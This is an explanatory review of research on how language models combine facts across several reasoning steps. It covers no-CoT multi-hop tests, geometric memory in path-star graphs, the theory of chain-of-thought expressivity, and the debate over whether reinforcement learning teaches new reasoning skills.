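GPT-4 (2023) answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge does not explain the errors of Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing.

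Filler gives the model more positions at which to process the question before it responds, though it contains no information about the answer and adds no layers. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler.

Another of Greenblatt's experiments compares recalling separate facts with using one fact to find the next. When asked to add two numbers from memory, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When they instead had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, they scored 7.3% and 36.0%, though these questions used a slightly different mix of facts. The models do much better when they can look up both facts in parallel than when one lookup depends on an earlier result. Wang and colleagues found the same difference in their small models.

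The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked a response wrong if it included reasoning. The model may still have done some reasoning unseen, and Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%.

### Why the results differ

Allen-Zhu put the facts in the prompt, while Greenblatt's models had to remember them. This difference can't explain why the larger models did better, because Claude Opus 4.5 also did well when Greenblatt gave it tables containing all the facts it needed. With the tables and the question repeated, it got every two-hop and three-hop question right and over 75% of the four-hop ones.

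Size and training are more likely explanations. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining on general text, while the commercial models are probably much larger and had further training, some of it on reasoning. Their developers don't publish enough detail to separate the effects of size and training. Newer models don't always do better, since Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's main test.

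Accuracy also depends heavily on which facts the questions use. Claude Opus 4 scored 52%, up from 31%, on a set of questions that Greenblatt expected to use better-known facts. Greenblatt also says that models seem to combine facts learned in pretraining much better than invented facts learned in later training, so the complete failures that Balesni and colleagues found may understate what models can do with ordinary knowledge.

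Architecture may matter too. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models on 24 questions, again without written steps. In one group of questions, the model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each harder version adds a step to identifying Belgrade.

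| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but Einstein's birth city instead of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops and Sol two or three. Subramani suspects that Astra does better because it is a looped transformer, and each pass through the layers gives it another chance to retrieve a fact. Looping helped the small models in the same way. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent, which Subramani thinks explains little. Comparing the two models can't show which explanation is right, since they presumably differ in other ways. Subramani also calls the study unsystematic, with only 20 to 50 attempts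 per question and no error bars.

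## Finding a path in a memorised graph

In the two-hop experiments, small transformers could rarely combine two facts when neither had been combined with other facts in training. But Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer of similar size can connect facts up to ten steps apart if the facts form the right kind of network. Their result, reported in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, is the strongest experimental challenge so far to the idea that a transformer stores facts as a lookup table.

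### The path-star task

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. A path-star graph has a central node, the root, and many separate arms of equal length leading away from it. The last node of each arm is its leaf. The task is to write out the path from the root to a given leaf. Only the first step requires a decision, because every later node leads to just one other. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the leaf, since each node has only one parent. But a language model that writes the path forwards has to get the first step right before it has written any of the later ones.

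Bachmann and Nagarajan designed this task in 2024 to make next-token prediction fail. In their version, each prompt lists the edges of a new graph with random labels. Noroozizadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2, 10 and 20 arms, and transformers did no better than chance even with two. During training, the model is given the correct path so far at each position, so it can predict every later node by finding the current node in the edge list and copying its neighbour, much as an induction head would. Once it can do that, predicting the later nodes doesn't help it learn how to choose the first one, so it guesses the first node.

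Noroozizadeh and colleagues then made the model memorise one fixed graph, with no list of edges in the prompt. The training data consisted of single edges, in both directions, and leaves, each followed by the full path to it from the root. A few "pause" tokens between the leaf and the path gave the model extra room to compute. The paths covered 75% of the arms. For the other arms, the model saw every edge but never a path.

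The test gave the model a leaf from one of those other arms and asked for the first node. On graphs with 10,000 arms and as many as 50,000 nodes, a 12-layer transformer was right up to 100% of the time, compared with 0.01% for guessing. It also did far better than chance on path lengths of up to 10. This held even when the researchers trained it only on the first node of each path, so it got no practice at the steps in between. Mamba, a model that doesn't use attention, succeeded too.

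The edges in the test arms are much like the isolated facts of the two-hop experiments, which ordinary transformers could not combine at all.

### Why a chain of lookups should fail

With a lookup table, the model would have to find the leaf's parent, then that node's parent, and so on up the arm. Learning to do this from the final answer alone should be extremely hard. If, for example, a network could perform any of ten operations at each of six steps, there would be a million possible chains, and a chain with one wrong step would usually do no better than a random one. Gradient descent needs small changes that lower the loss, and here there would be almost none. It would have to search more or less blindly through the possible chains, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the path.

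Earlier models that learned longer chains had easier tasks. Some trained on paths of different lengths, so they could learn the short ones first, or were tested on paths that overlapped with their training paths. In the path-star task, however, all the arms have the same length and share only the root.

However, this argument is only an intuition, and nobody has proved that this task is hard. Most of the existing proofs show that a large class of functions contains some that are hard to learn, which is little evidence about any particular function. Noroozizadeh and colleagues have some experimental support. When they froze the embeddings at random values, so that the model could store the edges only in its other layers, it failed to learn the task.

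### Two ways to store the same edges

The successful models seem to have stored the graph in a different form. In the lookup form, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues call associative memory, each node u has an arbitrary embedding e(u), and the edges are in a separate matrix W. The score for v as the next node after u is

score(u, v) = e(u)ᵀ W e(v), where W = the sum of e(a) e(b)ᵀ over all edges from a to b.

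In the other form, geometric memory, there is no separate matrix. Training moves the embeddings themselves, now written g(u), until their dot products reflect how close two nodes are in the graph:

score(u, v) = g(u)·g(v).

Take a graph of four nodes in a row:

A — B — C — D

For the lookup table, let the four embeddings be at right angles to one another. For the geometric version, put the nodes on a quarter circle, 30 degrees apart, so that A is (1, 0), B is (0.87, 0.5), C is (0.5, 0.87) and D is (0, 1). These are the scores when the model starts from A:

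| Next node | Steps from A | Lookup score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions reproduce the edges, because A's neighbour B gets the highest score of the three. But the geometric scores also show that C is closer to A than D is, although no training example mentioned A and C together. With the lookup table, one can only discover this by going through B. (The geometric version has a flaw, which is that A's score with itself is 1, higher than its score with B. A real network needs some way of suppressing this.)

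In a path-star graph, the same process would move the embeddings of each arm's nodes towards a shared direction. The model could then pick the root's neighbour that best matches the leaf, which takes one step however long the arm is. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that in their trained models, a leaf's embedding was closer to that of the first node on its own arm than to those of the first nodes on other arms, even for arms whose paths the model had not been trained on.

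Overlap between two keys caused interference in the outer-product memory, because it mixed a little of Tokyo into the answer for France. In geometric memory, the overlap between A and C carries the information the model needs.

This may also explain why the two-hop experiments were so much harder. Wang and colleagues had linked their entities at random, so three steps could reach almost any entity. Knowing that two entities are close would help little in finding the answer. The questions also named particular relations, such as "wife" and "born", and a single measure of closeness can't tell these apart.

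### Explanations that don't work

It is not obvious why a model would arrange its embeddings this way, since a lookup table fits the edges just as well. The arrangement can arise without practice at finding paths. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a model on single edges alone, the leaf and first node of each arm still ended up close together. After they trained that model on the first-node task, it did well on arms left out of that task's training.

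The networks also have enough room for a lookup table. On tiny graphs, the same networks memorised all the edges with frozen embeddings and one trainable layer, a setup in which a lookup table is the only option. When the embeddings could change, the geometry still appeared. In wide networks, it appeared even without weight decay or dropout, a common technique that keeps a network from relying too heavily on any one part.

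Gradient descent finds a lookup table of the edges before it finds the geometry. On a tiny path-star graph, a wide network could store the table in 2 training steps, whereas the geometry took about 100. This resembles grokking, where models also memorise first and reorganise later.

The last explanation Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider is that the geometry is simpler than a lookup table. Simplicity is usually why a network learns a pattern instead of memorising cases, but this requires the data to have a pattern that saves space. The other edges in a path-star graph don't help predict a missing one, so the model has to store them all. They calculate that the lookup table needs at most twice as many bits as the geometry, and in some versions no more. They concede that a subtler measure of simplicity might still favour the geometry.

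On the large graphs, the result depended on training the model on each edge in both directions. Language models that learn "A is followed by B" often can't recall A when given B, a weakness known as the reversal curse. A model that learned the edges only outwards from the root would have the same problem.

### Spectral bias

To find out where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a much simpler network, modelled on an older method called Node2Vec. It has an embedding for each node and uses the same embeddings to score the next node, with nothing in between. Because it has no matrix W, it can't store an ordinary lookup table.

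This network learns the smoothest patterns in the graph. A pattern here gives every node a number, with the numbers adding up to zero and their squares adding up to a fixed total. In the smoothest pattern, neighbours differ least. For the row of four nodes, it is roughly 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92. These numbers put the nodes in the right order, even though each training example covers only one pair. Further patterns, each a little less smooth, add more dimensions to the embedding. These patterns are eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from its edges, and the tendency to learn the smoothest ones is called a spectral bias.

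Smooth patterns contain information about distant nodes because they survive many steps through the graph. If every node repeatedly averages its number with those of its neighbours, patterns that change sharply from one node to the next soon disappear, while gradual ones last much longer. In a path-star graph, the smoothest patterns rise or fall along a whole arm, so they group the nodes by arm.

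Previous theories attributed this bias to outside pressure, such as embeddings too short to hold anything else, a penalty on large weights, or training on nodes several steps apart. Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed all three. They used embeddings of 100 numbers, more than the number of nodes in the graphs, and trained only on single edges with the usual cross-entropy loss. The network still learned just a few smooth patterns, and for a ring of nodes it used only two.

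They explain this partly with mathematics and partly from observations of training, and they have proved only part of the explanation. Each update to the embedding table V is proportional to C V, where C is a matrix that changes during training. The rougher patterns gradually fade from V, and C gradually stops acting on the smooth ones. The product C V therefore shrinks to zero, and learning stops with only the smooth patterns left.

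Even a full proof wouldn't solve the main puzzle, which is why a transformer ends up with the geometry when it could use either kind of memory. Studying the simple network can't explain this, because effectively only one kind is available to it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers use a mixture of both, because transformer embeddings form the same shapes as the simple network's but much less neatly. If so, there may be ways to make a transformer's memory more geometric.

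Some networks place neighbouring nodes far apart and nodes two steps apart close together, in a zigzag. This helps lower each node's score with itself, as the training data requires, because a node never follows itself there. The zigzag usually disappears when the researchers add examples in which nodes do follow themselves. They suggest that this is why identity examples, such as "Japan" followed by "Japan", helped models answer two-hop questions.

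### Several relations in one embedding

A path-star graph has only one kind of link, but facts about a country involve several, such as its capital, currency and language. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to N subjects with R relations each. They prove that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact with embeddings of only 6R log N + 1 numbers.

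In this construction, each subject's embedding consists of R blocks, one for each relation. The embedding for France would have a code for Paris in one block, a code for the euro in the next and a code for French in a third. When the question contains "capital", the feed-forward layer passes on the first block and suppresses the others. The layer holds no facts about France and only has to select a block, so its width also grows in proportion to R log N. The facts are stored in the embedding table instead, and the total number of parameters stays about the same. But as with the Engram table, a model fetches only the rows it needs, which takes less compute than multiplying by a large matrix.

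Ravfogel and colleagues' trained models learned a similar solution. With random facts covering 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a one-layer model needed embeddings of 128 numbers to learn every fact, or 512 if the embeddings were frozen at random values. The gap widened with more subjects, because the required size grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings could change, and with the number itself or its square root when they could not.

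Their best evidence comes from replacing all the facts with new random ones after training. They used their theory to calculate new embeddings for the subjects and left the feed-forward layer unchanged. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. A feed-forward layer that had stored the old facts could not have done this.

Questions with several hops require far more resources, because a subject with R relations has Rᵏ answers k hops away. Ravfogel and colleagues give three designs for these questions. The sizes below leave out constant factors.

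| Design | Layers | Embedding size | Feed-forward width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one hop per layer | k | k + log N + log R | N × R |
| Store every k-hop answer in the embedding | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| Write out each intermediate answer | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

The first design chains ordinary lookups, and each layer needs its own copy of all the facts, much as in the two-hop experiments. The second design works out all possible answers in advance, so the model only has to discard the wrong ones, but its embeddings grow exponentially with the number of hops.

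Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a model that answers immediately can't entirely avoid this storage requirement. Let D be the number of bits in one embedding and W the number in the attention and feed-forward layers. If D is smaller than R, W has to grow at least in proportion to N log N. If D is between R and Rᵏ, the layers still need at least about N/Rᵏ bits. The requirement disappears only when D exceeds Rᵏ. The proof counts the possible sets of facts and shows that a smaller model could not distinguish them all. Ravfogel and colleagues think the layers need more bits in the middle range than they could prove.

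Writing out the intermediate answer removes the problem because the model can then look up that answer's embedding, which contains the facts for the next hop. In an experiment with 2,048 subjects, a one-layer model that wrote out its steps was almost perfect with four hops and 16 relations. Without writing, its accuracy fell sharply with more hops and relations. This comparison is biased towards writing, though, because a one-layer model has no later layer for a second lookup, and it doesn't test the designs with k layers.

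### Models that memorise without geometry

Geometric memory does not always appear. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained eight-layer transformers to name a neighbour of each node in graphs of 60 nodes. Every model was right at least 99.9% of the time. They then used rank correlation to measure whether nodes farther apart in the graph also had vectors farther apart in the final layer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

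| Graph | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 |
| Ring | 0.04 |
| Three links from every node | 0.33 |
| Mostly local links with some random long ones | 0.63 |

The order was similar after training on edges in both directions, or on walks of eight nodes. Reddy and colleagues argue that geometry appears only if the nodes' roles differ enough. All the nodes in a ring are interchangeable, so the model can give them arbitrary codes.

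This conflicts with the neat rings that Noroozizadeh and colleagues found in their small networks. Any two arms of a path-star graph, which Reddy and colleagues did not test, could also swap places, so interchangeable nodes can't be enough to prevent a geometry. The methods may account for some of the disagreement. Reddy and colleagues' main results describe the final layer, whereas Noroozizadeh and colleagues mostly examined the input embeddings. A zigzag would also produce a low correlation, even though it is an orderly way to store the graph. Both groups used small models but different training settings, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues found can affect how geometric the memory is. At the least, perfect recall of the edges doesn't show that a model represents the graph's overall structure.

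### Near misses

Geometric memory is less exact than a lookup table. In the row of four nodes, C gets a score of 0.5 from A although no edge joins them. If the embeddings are too short or the graph too crowded, such a score could exceed that of a real edge, and the model would report a link that doesn't exist. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that the property that lets the model infer unseen connections could also produce false ones. They add that it may be hard to edit or delete one fact if its embedding also helps to represent many others.

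Ravfogel and colleagues found related errors when they made the embeddings too small. With 48 numbers per embedding, 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the model answered 59% of questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave the right subject's answer to a different question, as if it had named France's currency instead of its capital. Random errors would fit this pattern 0.37% of the time. For a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, only 39% of errors fit it.

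### A new kind of memory or a better-organised one

These results rule out one version of the associative-memory account, in which embeddings are arbitrary labels and all the knowledge is in the matrices between them. Many capacity calculations for transformers assume such labels, so they don't apply directly to a model that arranges its own embeddings.

Geometric memory can still count as associative memory in the broader sense of a store that returns a value when given something close to its key. It still compares vectors by their dot products and picks the best match, but training has placed the keys so that the best match can be an answer the model has never seen paired with the cue. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear how to separate the two kinds of storage in a network with many layers. It therefore seems better to treat geometric memory as a richer form of associative memory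 than as a replacement for it.

The path-star model also meets the definition of reasoning used here, but it does most of the combining during training. When asked about a leaf, it only has to make one comparison and need not represent any of the nodes in between.

It is still unclear how much of this happens in language models. The path-star experiments use one token per node, one type of link and graphs with a very regular shape, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues did not test large or pretrained models. Results on ordinary text are much weaker. Allen-Zhu's models with 8 billion parameters barely managed two hops between facts in a prompt, and Allen-Zhu expects three hops to need even larger training runs. Those facts were new in every prompt, so training could not have arranged them in advance. Transformers also failed the path-star task when the graph was in the prompt.

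There is some evidence of similar storage for real facts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained simple linear probes to predict facts about a subject from the vector at the last token of its name. They used facts from Wikipedia that three models with 1 to 14 billion parameters could already recall. The probes' top choice was right 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer. The probes worked best about three-quarters of the way up the network and less well on the first embeddings, so the layers probably add much of this information while processing the name. That would be consistent with earlier findings that feed-forward layers store facts. The probes show that the information is present in the vector, but Ravfogel and colleagues did not test whether these models use it to answer.

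## Reasoning in writing: chains of thought

A model that writes down its intermediate answers doesn't have to fit a whole chain of lookups into one pass through its layers. These written steps are called a chain of thought. Researchers have known since 2022 that models do much better on mathematics and multi-step questions if the prompt includes worked solutions, or just an instruction to think step by step. Developers now train their models to write such steps without being told to.

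### What changes when a model writes a step

Which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the name of the capital of the country where Mount Fuji stands? Answering this question takes four hops, from Mount Fuji to Japan, then to Tokyo, to 5 and to boron.

Suppose a model has 12 layers and each lookup takes three of them. To answer immediately, it has to reach Japan by layer 3, Tokyo by layer 6, the number 5 by layer 9 and boron by layer 12. It therefore needs a copy of the fact that element 5 is boron stored in layers 10 to 12, although a direct question about element 5 could use a copy stored in layers 1 to 3. If the model only reaches Japan at layer 5, it will run out of layers before it gets to boron.

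If the model can write, each pass needs only one lookup:

| Pass | Lookup | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mount Fuji, country | Japan |
| 2 | Japan, capital | Tokyo |
| 3 | Tokyo, number of letters | 5 |
| 4 | 5, element | boron |

After the first pass, "Japan" is part of the text, and the model reads it at layer 1 like any other token, so one copy of each fact in the lower layers is enough. The model also receives the intermediate result as the ordinary embedding of "Japan", which it has already learned to use as a key. Fu and colleagues repaired most of their looped model's errors by mixing such an embedding back into the vector between loops. A model that writes out its intermediate results gets such an embedding back at every step.

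Writing has drawbacks too. A vector can hold a blend of Japan and China, but the text will contain only one, and later steps will build on it even if it is wrong. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four are right 81% of the time. The model also has to choose the next lookup using only the question and what it has written so far. After writing "Tokyo", for example, it must count letters instead of recalling the city's mayor.

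### What a fixed number of layers can't do

In an arithmetic expression with many nested brackets, the value of each outer bracket depends on the ones inside it. A transformer works on all positions at once, but its number of layers limits how many operations it can do in a row.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a limit of this kind for arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a prime, which has only finitely many values. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its width grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, some expressions are too long for it to evaluate correctly without writing out steps. But a transformer with five layers and five heads per layer can write out a correct solution to an expression of any length, simplifying one operation at a time. Each token it writes is fed back into the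 first layer, so the number of sequential operations grows with the length of the solution. In the Mount Fuji example, four passes through 12 layers give a sequence of up to 48 layers.

The proof of the limit assumes, realistically, that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the input length. It also assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, some of which can take a majority vote. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Evaluating expressions is as hard as anything in NC¹, while fixed-depth transformers can only solve problems in TC⁰. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known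 results about transformers without a chain of thought place them in TC⁰.

How much writing does a model need? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different amounts add for an input of n tokens:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
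| Proportional to n | Simulate any finite-state machine |
| Any polynomial in n | Solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can follow a ball under one of five cups through a long series of swaps. A model can do the same by writing the ball's position after each swap. But if the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no model with a fixed number of layers can track the ball through series of every length without writing intermediate steps.

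Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer in their constructions. They also point out that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

Feng and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions on four tasks: expressions, systems of equations and two standard problems from algorithm textbooks. Three-layer transformers trained on step-by-step solutions were almost perfect on all four, including systems of five equations, whose solutions run to about 500 tokens. Models with three to five layers that had to answer immediately mostly scored below 60%. After training on expressions with up to 15 operations, the model that wrote its steps still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

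These theorems are about problems that grow without limit. They don't explain why large models struggle with four-hop questions when they can't write out intermediate steps, since such models have plenty of layers for four lookups.

### Learning from fragments

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, look for the explanation in the training data. Wikipedia's pages on countries give their capitals, and its pages on cities describe their climates, but a page on France usually doesn't describe the climate of Paris. A model trained on these pages has good information about each step, from country to capital and from capital to climate, but very little that directly connects a country to its capital's climate.

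A small calculation shows how writing helps. Suppose that A, B and C are each 0 or 1, that B matches A 90% of the time and that C matches B 90% of the time. The training data show A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If A is 1, the true probability that C is 1 is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

When asked directly about C, the model has no basis for an estimate and might answer 0.5. If it writes a value for B first, it will write B = 1 in 90% of its attempts and B = 0 in the rest. Averaging its estimates of C over many attempts gives 0.82. This works because A affects C only through B.

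Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps reduce the error in a simplified version of this setting. They then generated ten random networks of 100 such variables and trained a ten-layer transformer on samples from each. Each sample contained only a small neighbourhood of connected variables, and 25 strongly related pairs per network never appeared together. The models estimated these pairs much more accurately when they first wrote out other, self-selected variables.

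Several comparisons support the explanation. Writing irrelevant variables didn't help, so the benefit came from what the model wrote and not just from having more positions to compute with. Extra positions can help large models, as Greenblatt's filler shows, but that is a different effect. Writing also gave little benefit when each sample showed nearly all the variables. For pairs that had appeared together in small neighbourhoods, direct answers were already almost perfect.

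Training on small neighbourhoods also made learning faster. A model trained this way closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens when it wrote out intermediate steps. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do equally well, even though its training samples were complete and included the withheld pairs.

The networks in this study contain only yes-or-no variables, and the results depend on averaging over ten attempts. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, used a task closer to a chain of facts and examined how the model solved it. Letters have numerical values connected by fixed rules. For example, B is always A plus 1, and C is always B plus 2. The training sequences contain short pieces of a chain mixed with unrelated letters, as in "A=100, Z=3, B=101,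 H=1". At test time, the model must produce a complete chain, which never appears in training.

Without a worked example in the prompt, a three-layer model almost never wrote the right letters in the right order. But it gave the correct value for a letter if the earlier part of the chain was already there. One worked example, such as "A=100, B=101, C=103", sharply raised its score on complete chains. Given A=105, it could then continue with B=106 and C=108.

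Even very small transformers could do this. These are the results for chains of five letters, after training on pieces of up to three and with the best number of worked examples:

| Layers | Heads per layer | Complete chains correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 77.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 76.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 99.6% |

Yin and Wang found two mechanisms in the trained models. Induction heads find the matching place in the worked example and copy the letter that comes next. Attention then picks out the value of the preceding letter in the chain, and the model applies the stored rule to it. When Yin and Wang changed that value, a simple probe read the new number from the model's internal state about 74–82% of the time. For other values in the text, it succeeded less than 5% of the time. In the conference version of the paper, they also prove that a two-layer transformer can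 carry out this procedure, and they build its matrices as sums of outer products.

This is probably the clearest case of reasoning arising from associative memory. Copying selects the next fact, a stored rule supplies its value, and the written text keeps the result available for the next step. The final answer was in neither the training data nor the prompt. However, the worked example gives the model the steps and their order, and working these out is often the hardest part of a real problem.

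Success also depended on the length of the training pieces relative to the full chain. Models did poorly when this ratio was below about 0.3 and did well when it was higher. Yin and Wang describe this as emergence, but the threshold is in a property of the training data. GPT-2-style models with 12 and 36 layers showed the same pattern.

### Does reinforcement learning create new skills?

Reinforcement learning gives a model practice at choosing its own steps, without showing it which ones to take. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. This has greatly improved scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches new skills or makes models use their existing ones more reliably.

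Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make the best-known case that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more likely to produce reasoning they were already capable of. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher with 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it.

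An example with two problems shows how this can happen. If the original model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@128 is about 92%. Suppose training raises the chance on one problem to 60% and lowers it on the other to zero. Pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@128 falls to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and it wrote at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On the two problems where they checked, it also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. In contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions let it solve more problems at every number of attempts. They conclude that the original model sets the limit on what current reinforcement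 learning can achieve, but say that larger-scale training or better exploration might change this.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reply that these tests used problems the models could already solve. Training does little to teach a model a new skill if it can earn the reward without it. They therefore designed a task that was new to the model, using 25 functions that change a string of letters and have meaningless names. One removes repeated letters, and another puts quotation marks around each letter. Llama 3.1 8B first learned each function separately. They then hid the definitions and trained the model on questions that apply one function to the result of another. They tested it on combinations of functions it had never practised combining.

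| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Practice with pairs also raised accuracy on four-function questions from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two functions together. The share of its responses to three-function questions that ignored the combination fell from over half to none, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

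On easy questions, Yuan and colleagues, like Yue and colleagues, found that the gap between the two models shrank with more attempts. On questions with five functions, the gap grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on strings roughly doubled the score on puzzles with three numbers, from 17% to 35%, but only if the model had already learned the basics of Countdown.

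It is less clear that the model learned to combine skills from nothing, because Llama had presumably seen many nested functions in computer code. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports an experiment on chained problems in arithmetic with a finite set of numbers. With reinforcement learning, the model learned to solve chains of three to five parts, but only if earlier training had included two-part chains. Otherwise it did not improve, even though it could do each part separately. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible explanation for both results is that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on, and Llama's pretraining had made them possible.

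This may also explain why *OMEGA* (2025) found little benefit for combined skills in mathematics. Models often scored above 69% on the individual skills they had practised, but in almost every case they failed on problems that needed two of them together, which the training did not include. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improves the individual skills, with less benefit in the reverse direction.

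The strongest evidence for new procedures comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a transformer from scratch to simplify strings of symbols by fixed rules, so they knew everything in its pretraining data and could check every step it wrote. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers, and it learned to solve problems that it had rarely solved before this stage, even when given far more attempts. It first became more reliable at applying single rules, then began to combine several rules into one valid step and reuse these steps on other problems. A model trained to imitate its own correct solutions improved early but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts.

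Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before training, it rarely found valid compressed solutions in 1,024 attempts. After training, it could find them within 16. The outcome in the small model depended on pretraining having already organised the single rules into procedures that the model could later compress.

Some limits remain. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write programs that simulate moving objects. Their success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70% on unfamiliar combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity, but stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that in Countdown, models learned balanced expressions like (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones.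 They kept struggling with expressions that put most of the operations on the right, like a − (b ÷ (c + d)). A model that writes from left to right may have to commit to the first number, a, before it has worked out the rest, much as it had to commit to the first node in the path-star task.

The two sides partly use different standards for what counts as a new skill. If a model can produce a solution once in a thousand attempts, Yue and colleagues count the solution as already within its reach. But a model that needs a thousand attempts is of little use unless someone can check them all. The later experiments make it hard to maintain that reinforcement learning only reorders existing solutions. They also suggest that reinforcement learning builds new procedures from parts learned in earlier training, and that it often needs some examples of parts already working together.

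### Matching fragments of old solutions

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that models reason in any general way. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, makes the most detailed argument for this view. It represents each problem as a graph of intermediate results, and tests models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell as the graphs became deeper. Models were more likely to be right when the training data contained matching fragments of the graph. After training on written solutions, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones.

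On this view, a chain of thought is a series of familiar fragments. It looks like reasoning as long as each fragment resembles something in the training data, and it breaks down when the problem needs an unfamiliar one. Errors also accumulate, so if each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step solution is right only 37% of the time. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues more generally, on theoretical grounds, that chains of thought are "constrained imitation" of patterns from pretraining.

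There is good evidence that models match fragments, but this doesn't show that they can't reason. We would expect an associative memory to work with fragments. Yin and Wang's model also matched small fragments, and it joined them into chains it had never seen. Whether a model can do this depends on how small and general its fragments are. If it has stored single steps, it can arrange them in new ways instead of only repeating whole solutions. A more serious problem is that errors multiply in long solutions, although a model can correct some of them by checking its work.

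In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published a related challenge, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that write long chains of thought on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of disks. Near that point the models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm did not prevent the collapse.

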